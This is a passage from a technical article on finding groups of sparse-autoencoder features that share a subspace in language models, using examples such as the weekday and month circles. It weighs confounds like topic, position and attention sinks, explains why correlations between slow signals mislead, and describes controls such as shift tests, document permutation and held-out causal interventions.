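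In the Wikipedia data, words formed clusters by meaning when the network had 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 and returned when the researchers added weight decay. A network with 1,000 dimensions arranged the twelve months in calendar order around a circle. This matches the data, in which January appears more often with February and December than with August. Seasonal words such as "Christmas" and "summer" pointed towards the months they appear with. A two-layer transformer trained to list every word that had appeared so far in a text developed similar clusters and a similar circle.

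The month circle is weaker evidence for a subspace group than it looks. A decoder without a ReLU recovered the months almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.98. Two coordinates could not encode that much information about twelve words that occur in many combinations, so the month directions must span close to twelve dimensions. The circle shows only the two leading components of those directions. As Prieto and colleagues increased the number of dimensions, the months eventually became perpendicular, while the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, kept their ordered structure for longer.

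A network can also use both solutions, even for the same word. One network barely reconstructed "Beatles" when it was the only word present, but in real texts the word's R² was above 0.5 because related words supplied the missing signal. Interference improved the reconstruction in 81% of the test samples that contained the word. When the related words appeared without it, the ReLU and a negative bias prevented a false positive.

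In a network with 800 dimensions, the researchers classified the 522 most frequent words as recoverable by a linear decoder and 4,073 others as needing a non-linear one. The first group may be weaker evidence for constructive interference than its size suggests, because a word qualifies if a linear decoder recovers it and its direction overlaps with at least one other. A frequent word with a dimension nearly to itself would therefore qualify too.

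The results are consistent with those of Elhage and colleagues, because the two groups studied different kinds of dependence. In the earlier experiments, co-firing features switched on together but had independent strengths, so ten features carried ten separate quantities and needed ten dimensions. In the Wikipedia data, a few broad patterns account for much of the variation, so words can share dimensions. It is unsettled which description fits a large language model. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) calls it an open question whether networks filter out interference or use it.

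If the constructive account is right, co-occurrence is harder to treat as a confound. The month circle in these networks comes from which words appear in the same passages, a correlation that a careful researcher would try to remove. Doing so would hide the statistic that produced the circle. Without that correction, though, "Christmas" would be grouped with December, and their directions are in fact aligned even though Christmas is not a month.

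### Circles that co-occurrence did not produce

Some features share a subspace for a reason other than co-occurrence. Prieto and colleagues distinguish presence-coding features, which record whether something is there, from value-coding features, which record a number such as a coordinate or the cosine of an angle. If a model needs that number for a calculation, examples plotted by it will form a map or a circle even if they never occur together.

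They tested this with two tasks designed to have no correlations in their data. One network learned to predict which of eight compass directions leads from one American city to another, using the 1,000 largest cities. Another learned to add whole numbers modulo 113. No pair of cities or numbers appeared more than once, so co-occurrence could not have shaped the geometry. Even so, the first network represented the cities in a map-like layout, and a linear probe trained on some cities predicted the coordinates of others with an R² of 0.98. The second network represented the numbers as points on circles.

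The networks also used these subspaces. The table shows accuracy after the researchers removed either everything outside the value-coding subspace or the subspace itself.

| What remains | Compass directions | Addition modulo 113 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding subspace | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except that subspace | 22.4% | 3.1% |

A method based on co-occurrence would find nothing here, although these are among the best examples of subspaces that a network computes with. This is a weakness of the method, because such subspaces are probably what researchers most want to find.

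Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the arrangement of features matches their co-activation pattern. A match suggests presence-coding, and structure without a co-activation pattern suggests value-coding. The check is often inconclusive in natural text. For example, the calendar determines both which months are close in value and which appear together. A better test would be a variable whose opposite values often occur together. "Hot" and "cold" are far apart as temperatures but common in the same sentence, so value-coding should place them far apart and presence-coding should place them close together.

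The weekday circle in real language models shows signs of both. Engels and colleagues changed a model's answers to calendar questions by moving a point around the circle, which suggests that the circle represents a value. Gupta and colleagues found seven separate states with little in between, which looks more like a record of which day is present. Prieto and colleagues allow for such mixtures and suggest that the representation of a city might have one component for its identity and another for its coordinates.

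### Features that fire on the same token

Studies of real SAEs differ widely in the length of the window within which they count features as occurring together. Clarke and colleagues used the shortest window, a single token. In GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, they linked features by Jaccard similarity and removed weak links until no cluster had more than 200 features, which left only a small fraction of features in clusters. On Gemma, as expected from the evidence on attention sinks, the start-of-text token dominated the links until they excluded it.

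Their weekday cluster in GPT-2 shows how co-firing can group features that never fire together. The cluster has eight features. Seven respond to one day each, and the eighth fires when the day's name has no space before it, as in "Monday" at the start of a line. The method grouped the seven day features only because each is linked to the eighth, so it would not have found the group if the SAE had lacked a feature for this typographical detail.

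The month cluster has the same structure, but it leaves out May. GPT-2's SAE has a feature for May, but the method did not link it to any other feature. A cluster of number words in Gemma also covers "two" to "ten" but leaves out "one". Clarke and colleagues trained a probe to detect number words and found that the feature for "one" was closer in direction to the probe than the features in the cluster were. Grouping by direction would probably have included it.

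Ambiguity is a third explanation, which applies to other clusters. GPT-2 has separate features for "how" as a question and "how" as a matter of degree, and both fire on phrases that could be read either way, so the plot shows a smooth continuum between the two meanings. This continuum may reflect the model's uncertainty about a word rather than a variable in the world, and a co-firing statistic would be the same in both cases.

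The claim that these clusters map interpretable subspaces also needs care. Clarke and colleagues say they represented each token by the activations of the features in a cluster and applied principal component analysis to those activations. This gives every feature its own perpendicular axis, whatever its decoder direction. The resulting plots, including the striking ring of weekdays, show how the features divide up the tokens, but they do not test whether the decoder directions share a low-dimensional space.

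Clarke and colleagues compared SAEs from 768 to 49,152 features wide and found that clusters became smaller and rarer as width increased. Part of this decline would occur even with no change in how features depend on each other. If about 30 features fire on every token at any width, the average pair fires together about 4,100 times less often in the widest SAE than in the narrowest. The researchers also compared each width with what independence would predict, and found that fewer pairs fired together more often than chance in wider SAEs. This is better evidence, although splitting objects into narrower features would have the same effect.

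### Features that fire within 16 tokens

The partners that Luo and colleagues found with a 16-token window formed topic groups, such as sports or family. Another of their experiments bears on geometry. They extended their test of whether features from earlier tokens improve an ordinary SAE's reconstruction, by letting each earlier feature add back, with learned weights, the directions of eight other features as well as its own. The researchers compared four ways to choose those eight:

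- its co-activating partners;
- random features;
- random features that don't fire near it but overlap with its decoder direction as much as its partners do;
- the features whose decoder directions are closest to its own.

The third choice is the important control because two features with overlapping directions can help to reconstruct each other's contribution even if they have no other connection. Comparing co-activating partners with features that overlap just as much but don't co-activate isolates what co-activation adds. Partners improved the reconstruction only slightly more than these controls did, and the nearest directions helped more than the partners. Luo and colleagues had expected partners to do better, and they conclude that the useful information from earlier tokens lies mainly along each feature's own direction.

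If partners were usually coordinates of one changing variable, an earlier value should help predict the next one. For example, after a diary entry for Monday, it would be reasonable to predict some weight on the Tuesday direction. The small gain is therefore mild evidence against the idea that most partners are related in this way. It is only mild because the experiment measures what the SAE failed to reconstruct, so knowing about an earlier Monday doesn't improve the prediction on a token where the Tuesday feature is already firing. The result is also an average over the whole dictionary, which could easily hide a few dozen real groups.

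### Features that fire within 256 tokens

At the coarsest scale, co-occurrence and direction are definitely linked. Li and colleagues compared their co-occurrence clusters from 256-token blocks with a second clustering of the same Gemma-2-2B features, by the cosine similarity of decoder directions. The adjusted mutual information between the two clusterings, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 954 standard deviations above what they got by shuffling the labels. They also trained a classifier to predict a feature's co-occurrence cluster from its direction, and it scored 74 standard deviations above the same test on random directions.

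These numbers rule out chance, but they don't show how strong the agreement is. With 16,384 features, the agreement between shuffled labels is almost the same every time, so even modest agreement lies hundreds of standard deviations above the shuffled average. For two clusters of equal size, 954 standard deviations corresponds to an adjusted mutual information of only about 0.06, equivalent to 64% of features being in matching clusters when chance would give 50%. For eight equal clusters, the adjusted mutual information would be about 0.14.

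Li and colleagues also found that a feature tends to co-occur more with the features closest to it in direction than with random features. The tendency was stronger at layer 12 than at layer 0, where many features each respond to a single token. This fits the constructive account better than it fits the prediction that co-occurring features should be perpendicular.

A small shared component could produce all of this. Suppose every feature that fires mainly in code has 9% of its squared length along one common "this is code" direction, and the features are otherwise unrelated. Any two of them would have a cosine similarity of 0.09. Random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions have similarities of about 0.02 in size, so a classifier could easily separate the code features from the others, even though the code features share only a one-dimensional subspace.

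The difference in windows also explains why the toy theory of Elhage and colleagues and this measurement can both be right. Interference is harmful only when two features are active in the same vector. Features for "function" and "return" may fire in the same block of code hundreds of times without being active on the same token, so their overlap does little harm. In the networks trained by Prieto and colleagues, one vector must represent every word in a passage. A language model's activations fall between these cases, since each one represents the current token along with some of its context. Prieto and colleagues found that longer passages made constructive interference more effective, so features that carry context may be more likely to share directions than features for individual tokens.

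### What SAE training adds

All three measurements describe SAE features, and the SAE's own training affects both when features fire and where they point. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, measure the interaction between two features as the product of three quantities:

interaction = (dᵢ·dⱼ) × P(both fire) × E[fᵢfⱼ | both fire]

The interaction between two features is the product of the overlap of their decoder directions, how often they fire together, and the average product of their activations when both fire. Neighbouring days on an evenly spaced weekday circle have an overlap of 0.62 but never fire together, so their interaction is zero and creates no pressure during training to reduce the overlap.

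Overlap between co-firing features is different. Consider an SAE with tied weights, meaning that it uses the same directions to detect features and to reconstruct them, and suppose it has no bias terms. If features 1 and 2 fire together and the reconstruction is as good as these two directions allow, the SAE's score for feature 1 is

d₁·x = f₁ + (d₁·d₂)f₂

The score is also the activation f₁, so the second term must be zero, which requires the directions to be perpendicular. This pushes the SAE towards perpendicular directions for features that fire together, even if the model's own directions overlap. Adding a bias b₁ relaxes this constraint, because a negative bias can cancel a typical value of (d₁·d₂)f₂. Separate detection weights relax it further. In SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, Costa and Tolooshams found that the constrained designs selectively reduced overlap among co-firing features,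 while the freer ones kept some constructive overlap. Researchers usually study SAEs of the freer kind, in which this effect is probably weaker.

Ordinary SAEs also introduce a distortion, called feature absorption. Suppose a model has perpendicular directions for "animal" and "dog", and both are active whenever the text mentions a dog. An SAE that has to keep the number of active features low can use one feature for dogs instead of two, by learning a feature for the sum of the two directions and using its plain "animal" feature only for other animals. The SAE's two features then never fire together and, if both components have equal strength, have a cosine similarity of 0.71, even though the model's own two features always fire together on dogs and have a similarity of 0. Clarke and colleagues suspect that something similar explains why "one" is missing from their number cluster.

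Absorption may help explain why Costa, Fel and colleagues found that existing SAEs, including those designed for hierarchies, could not faithfully recover an artificial hierarchy. Their alternative finds the feature that best matches the activation, subtracts that feature's contribution, and repeats the search on what remains. This recovered the hierarchy better, but the subtraction also favours sets of active features that are nearly perpendicular. Using this method to test whether co-firing features are perpendicular would therefore bias the result towards finding that they are.

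The set of active features can also change when the object in the text does not. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared the features that fire on a noun with and without adjectives before it. Some of the noun's original features stopped firing when adjectives were added, even though a yellow shovel, for example, is still a shovel. The amount of change in the features matched poorly with people's judgements of how much the concept had changed. In artificial data with known features, sufficiently wide SAEs behaved additively, keeping the original features active as new ones joined them. The loss of features in real text could come from the SAE or from the transformer, whose activation on "shovel" also changes when an adjective comes first.

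An SAE that fixes the number of active features per token adds some competition between features, because each one that switches on forces another off. If exactly 20 of 16,384 features fired at random on every token, any two would have a correlation of −0.00006. That is negligible on average, but the competition is mostly between features that respond to the same tokens, which are the most likely to belong to the same group.

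*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that an SAE feature's detection weights and the selection rule determine whether it fires, while its decoder direction determines only what it adds when it does. An SAE can therefore learn the right decoder direction for an object but almost never use it, because the selection rule usually picks another feature instead. Grouping by firing would miss such a feature, while grouping by direction would include it even though it contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction.

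## Which controls separate real groups from confounded ones

Unrelated features can vary together by chance, as well as because of topic, position or attention sinks. Chance correlations are far more common between features that change slowly across tokens than between those that change quickly, and standard significance tests don't account for this.

### Why significance tests fail for slow signals

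Yule (1926), in *Why do we Sometimes get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?*, gave the classic example. From 1866 to 1911, the Church of England's share of marriages and the death rate both fell, with a correlation of 0.95. By the usual formula, chance correlations over those 46 years should have had a standard deviation of about 0.15, so a correlation this high looked practically impossible by chance. Yule still thought it was due to chance and would disappear over a much longer record.

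He explained this with two sine waves a quarter of a cycle apart. Their correlation over a full cycle is zero. Over a short stretch, each wave is nearly a straight line, so the correlation is usually close to +1 or −1. Short stretches therefore give extreme values most often, even though the true value is zero.

Neuroscientists have recently returned to the problem because recordings of brain activity drift. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* recounts a satirical 2021 study in which 70% of neurons in the mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, simulated neurons that drifted at random passed a standard test for encoding the value of an action, and more passed when the drift was larger. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, simulated ten drifting neurons over 200 trials and used them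 to predict an unrelated behaviour. The standard significance test found a relationship in all 1,000 simulations.

The standard test counts every time step as separate evidence. If two series are unrelated, the variance of their chance correlation is about 1/n times the sum, over all lags, of the product of their autocorrelations. Suppose the autocorrelations at lag k are aᵏ and bᵏ. The sum is then 1 + 2(ab + (ab)² + …) = (1 + ab)/(1 − ab), so n tokens are worth only

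effective sample size = n(1 − ab)/(1 + ab)

*Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* (Afyouni, Smith and Nichols, 2019) traces this formula to work by Bartlett in 1935. The table applies it to 1,000 tokens. The last column gives the approximate share of unrelated pairs that would be significant in an ordinary test at the 5% level.

| Lag-one autocorrelations | Effective sample size | Standard deviation of chance correlations | False positives |
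|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 5% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 600 | 0.04 | 13% |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 105 | 0.10 | 53% |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 10 | 0.32 | 84% |
| 0.99 and 0 | 1,000 | 0.03 | 5% |

The last row shows that the problem arises only when both signals are slow, and a search for slow features selects exactly those pairs.

Afyouni and colleagues showed the effect by correlating one region of a person's brain with 114 regions of another person's brain. About six correlations should have been significant by chance. The ordinary test found 40, and a test corrected for autocorrelation found three.

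For two signals that are constant within a document, a and b are both 1 and the effective sample size is zero. Each signal takes only one value in the document, however long it is, so testing whether the two are related requires comparing documents. In a corpus of 1,000 documents with 1,000 tokens each, chance correlations between such signals have a standard deviation of about 0.03, whereas treating all the tokens as independent would give 0.001. Researchers should therefore resample whole documents, not tokens, when they compute error bars or significance.

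Harris reaches the same conclusion by defining a correlation between time series as a relationship that holds consistently across repeats of the experiment, not across time points within one. Neuroscientists may have only a handful of recording sessions, but someone studying a language model can easily repeat the experiment on thousands of documents.

More documents will remove accidental correlations of the kind Yule described, but not confounds. The drug-name and body-part features from the first section would correlate in every new sample of texts, and the correlation would become more statistically significant as the sample grew. The remaining controls address confounds, and their order matters.

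### Cleaning the activations

Sink tokens distort every average that includes them, so they have to be removed first. If the first token's projection onto a feature's direction is 100 standard deviations above the other tokens' average, it raises the document's mean by 1 standard deviation in a 100-token text and by 0.1 in a 1,000-token text. Subtracting document means before removing the first token would therefore make every such feature's values depend partly on the text's length.

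If dropping the first position isn't enough, researchers can exclude all tokens whose activations have extremely large norms. This removes the shared jumps but not slower drift. It also removes any feature that fires only at sinks, which matters little when looking for variables such as the weekday. A cutoff set too low would also discard ordinary tokens whose activations have large norms.

Subtracting the average activation at each position, as in Song and Zhong's decomposition, removes drift that all texts share. Variance can still change with position, and such changes were enough to link the energies of independent running means, so it is better to also divide by the standard deviation at each position. Neither step removes cycles that restart with every sentence or paragraph.

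The averages for late positions can also be misleading if documents differ in length. Only long documents reach position 5,000, so the average there partly reflects what is typical of long documents, such as books and legal filings. Cutting all texts to the same length avoids this. The main drawback of subtracting position averages is that it removes the position curve, along with part of any real variable that tends to change with position, such as progress from introduction to conclusion.

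Subtracting each document's mean removes the effects of topic, language and style that stay constant throughout the document, but not the effects of topics or layout patterns that change within it. It also destroys some real structure, which is the main argument against relying on it.

### Comparing like with like

The contrastive loss that Bhalla and colleagues use favours codes that identify the document. Drawing all the other pairs in a batch from the same document would remove this advantage. The table extends the earlier calculation for batches of 1,024 pairs, and lower values are better. It assumes a long document in which each day of the week takes up an equal share.

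| What the code names | Other pairs from other documents | Other pairs from the same document |
|---|---|---|
| The document | 5.93 | 6.93 |
| One of 100 subjects | 5.95 | 6.93 |
| Which tenth of the text the token is in | 6.10 | 6.10 |
| The current weekday | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| Nothing (a constant code) | 6.93 | 6.93 |

When negatives come from the same document, a code that identifies the document or its subject does no better than a constant code. A code for the weekday now does better than both, but a code for position does better still. Same-document negatives therefore need a correction for position, and they still reward codes for topics that change within a text. They also provide no training incentive for the SAE to represent a variable that stays constant throughout a document, even if that variable has real geometry.

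Matching is less destructive than document centring because it keeps differences between documents of the same class. A researcher sorts documents by topic, language and format, computes the covariance separately within each class, and averages the results. Features for historical periods could still vary together across a set of French legal texts, for example. However, matching removes only differences that the labels record. If one text labelled "medicine" is about surgery and another is about insurance, features for surgical instruments and anaesthetics would still rise and fall together.

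The best way to match texts is to write them yourself. Harris recommends randomised experiments wherever possible, and they are much easier to run on a language model than on a mouse. A researcher could take one diary, assign its weekdays at random, and run hundreds of versions through the model. Topic, length and layout would be the same in every version, so differences in the features' activity would have to come from the days. To test significance, the researcher would compare the real assignment with others drawn by the same random rule. Harris calls these alternatives pseudosessions, and *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* used them to test whether neurons responded to the side on which a stimulus appeared.

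Randomised diaries can show that seven features respond to the day, but not that the seven share a plane. They also work only for variables that somebody has already thought of.

### Shifting and permuting

To test groups from an unsupervised search, the researcher needs a null distribution, the range of values the statistic would take if the features were unrelated. Yuan and Shou (2024) explain in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series* that shuffling the tokens of one feature's series gives a misleading null distribution because it destroys the series' autocorrelation. The shuffled correlations are then too small, so the real one looks unusually large by comparison.

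Sliding one feature's series along the document keeps its slowness. In *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (2020), Harris takes the central segment of one series and compares it with segments of the other at every shift from −N to N tokens. Let m be the number of shifts, including zero, at which the association is at least as strong as at zero. If the series are unrelated and the shifted one is stationary, then

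P(m ≤ M) ≤ M/(N + 1)

With N = 19, the true alignment must score higher than all 38 others to be significant at the 5% level. In simulations with slowly switching two-state series, the test found a false association in 10 of 1,000 unrelated pairs and detected the real one in 869 of 1,000 related pairs. Yuan and Shou independently proved an equivalent result. When Harris wrapped the end of a series round to its beginning instead of trimming it, the jump at the join produced many more false positives.

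Both features stay in the same document, so a constant topic contributes equally at every shift. The drug-name and body-part features fire independently within each medical document, so they would correctly fail the test.

The test has little power for very slow features, because a small shift barely changes them. A signal with a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.99 still has a correlation of 0.90 with itself after ten tokens and 0.37 after 100, so shifts need to be several hundred tokens long. The test also assumes stationarity, but Lubana and colleagues found that activation statistics change along a text. Shifting a mildly non-stationary series did no harm in Harris's simulations, but the test's guarantee holds only for stationary series.

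Permuting documents pairs one feature's series from one document with the other feature's series from another document of the same length. Harris tested the equivalent method, permuting recording sessions, and found no excess false positives. The method needs at least five documents, because five can be rearranged in 120 ways and four in only 24.

| | Shifting within a document | Permuting documents |
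|---|---|---|
| Slowness of each feature | Kept | Kept |
| Constant topic, language and style | Kept | Broken |
| Shared drift with position | Broken | Kept |
| Token-by-token alignment | Broken | Broken |

If a null preserves an effect, that effect can't make a group look significant against it. Shifting controls for topic and permuting controls for position, so a group should beat both nulls. A confounded group can still do so, however. Two features that fire almost only near the start of medical papers would beat the shifted series because of position and the permuted series because of topic. Permuting only among medical papers controls for both, which is another reason to label documents first.

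### Geometry and held-out text

The last step is to test a surviving group's geometry and its effect on the model, using documents that weren't used to find the group. Other parts of the same documents are not enough, because a feature that happens to follow the topic in the first half of a text will probably still follow it in the second. Harris found a similar problem with drifting neurons in simulations. When he held out random time points, the neurons appeared to predict an unrelated behaviour in every simulation. When he held out continuous blocks from the same session, they still did so in 54% of simulations for one type of behaviour and 92% for another.

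A candidate group's geometry is best compared with that of other feature sets that have similar firing rates and fire together equally often. If those sets span equally few dimensions, the candidate's low dimension is not evidence of a shared object. Moving a point within the subspace is a more informative test of causal effect than deleting the subspace, because deleting the sink features also damages the model badly. Engels and colleagues' interventions on the weekday circle are a good template, especially if the researcher adds moves of the same size in unrelated directions.

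### The case against over-correction

All these controls can also remove what the researcher is looking for. Document centring is the worst in this respect, because it removes any variable that stays constant within a text. For example, the language of a text and the era it describes may both have real geometry, with related languages or neighbouring decades close together, and centring would erase it.

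Centring also removes variance from variables that change within a text. Subtracting the mean from a signal with a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.99 removes about 18% of its variance in a 1,000-token text and 73% in a 100-token text. Pure noise loses only 1% in the shorter text, so the control weakens slow features more than fast ones. Instead of discarding the document means, it makes more sense to analyse them separately, with one observation per document and matching for topic.

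A similar objection applies to correlating changes from one step to the next, which removes nonsense correlations but also almost all of the slow variation the method was meant to find. *Population Size Predicts Lexical Diversity, but so Does the Mean Sea Level* simulated 10,000 random series with an upward trend, and more than half had a correlation above 0.75 with global sea level. With year-to-year changes, the average correlation was zero and none exceeded 0.37. The slow variation is lost because most of a slow feature's change from one token to the next is noise.

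Removing a component that all features share can create false relationships between them. Suppose five features equal a signal A, five others equal an independent signal B, and a researcher subtracts the average of all ten from each. The average is (A + B)/2, so the first five become (A − B)/2 and the others become (B − A)/2, which gives the two independent groups a correlation of exactly −1. Brain-imaging researchers have argued for years over a version of this problem in global signal regression, which removes the average signal of the whole brain from every region and can produce negative correlations between regions.

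Removing the first principal component to get rid of sinks could create a negative correlation between two unrelated groups of SAE features, making them look like opposite ends of one variable. This error would be easy to miss because tiling also produces negative correlations. Excluding the sink tokens instead avoids the risk.

Reporting the result before and after each control lets readers see which one made a group disappear. A group that disappears when sink tokens are removed was probably an artefact. If it disappears only after document centring, it could be either a confound or a real variable that rarely changes, but the risk of removing a real variable does not make raw correlations safer.

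### What temporal methods have controlled for

Luo and colleagues used several of these controls. They left out the beginning-of-sequence position when they trained their SAEs, including their own version of the Temporal SAE. This excludes sinks at the first token but not at delimiters. To test whether earlier activations help reconstruction, they compared real context with context from unrelated documents, which is close to a document permutation. They held out whole source documents when they probed for subject. They computed confidence intervals for the prompt-injection interventions by resampling entire agent trajectories, the correct unit, 500 times.

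Bhalla and colleagues do not mention excluding sink tokens when they describe their training, and neither paper's training description mentions subtracting position or document means. Neither paper reports shifting one feature's series against another's in its main experiments. Lubana and colleagues did subtract the average at each position before measuring how much the context explains, and they compared the activations with a stationary surrogate.

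Bhalla and colleagues and Luo and colleagues tested causal effects by steering with single features and by pushing a monitor's activations along a direction built from up to 128 features. They did not test whether any of these features share a subspace. Neither paper set out to find subspace groups, so the missing controls matter mainly to someone who wants to use their slow features to find such groups.

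### A hypothetical group, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a researcher has 4,000 English texts of 1,000 tokens each, a tenth of them travel diaries, and sets half of the texts aside. In the other half, a search for steady combined activity returns eleven SAE features. The researcher doesn't yet know what these features respond to. Seven of them track the current day in diaries, with exactly one active at a time and each active equally often. The other four respond to certain line breaks, the openings of texts, diaries in general and the word "appointment".

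Excluding tokens with extreme activations removes the line-break feature, which fired only on them. Subtracting the mean at each position removes the link between the opening feature and Monday, which arose because many of the diaries begin on a Monday. Document centring reduces the diary feature to zero because it was constant within every text. It would do the same to the Tuesday feature in a diary whose entries were all for Tuesdays. Eight features remain after these controls. There is no contrastive training to correct for, and restricting the comparison to diaries with a similar layout changes nothing, because "appointment" appears in the same diaries as the days.

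Shifting separates them if the researcher measures the variance, across tokens, of the number of active day features. The correlation between pairs is the wrong statistic because the day features never fire together. In the original diaries, exactly one day feature is active on every token, so the variance is zero. If the researcher shifts only the Wednesday series, some tokens have two active features and others have none, and the variance rises to about 0.24. Adding the "appointment" feature, which fires on 1% of tokens whatever the day, raises the variance by about 0.01. Shifting its series doesn't change the variance, so the researcher can drop it from the group. The same test would have excluded the diary feature without any centring.

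To permute documents, the researcher takes each of the seven series from a different diary, which gives a variance of about 0.86. If none of 199 such rearrangements gives a variance as low as the real one, the p-value is 1/200, or 0.005.

The researcher has seven features that are active one at a time, but could still be wrong about their geometry. Features for seven kinds of diary entry, such as meals, travel and weather, would pass the same tests if exactly one of them were active at every token. If their decoder directions were unrelated, the best-fitting plane would capture only about 30% of the directions' total squared length, compared with 100% for seven directions around a circle. Suppose the plane captures 80% for the researcher's features and around 35% for comparison sets of features that are also active one at a time.

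The researcher then takes passages from the held-out diaries where the current day is Tuesday, moves the activation to Thursday's position in the plane, and checks whether the model now predicts that "tomorrow" is Friday instead of Wednesday. Moves of the same size in other directions should not have this effect. Finally, the researcher repeats the intervention on bus timetables, which use the same seven days but have little else in common with a diary. If the intervention works only in diaries, the plane probably represents something about how diaries are written, and the researcher should not call the group a representation of the weekday.
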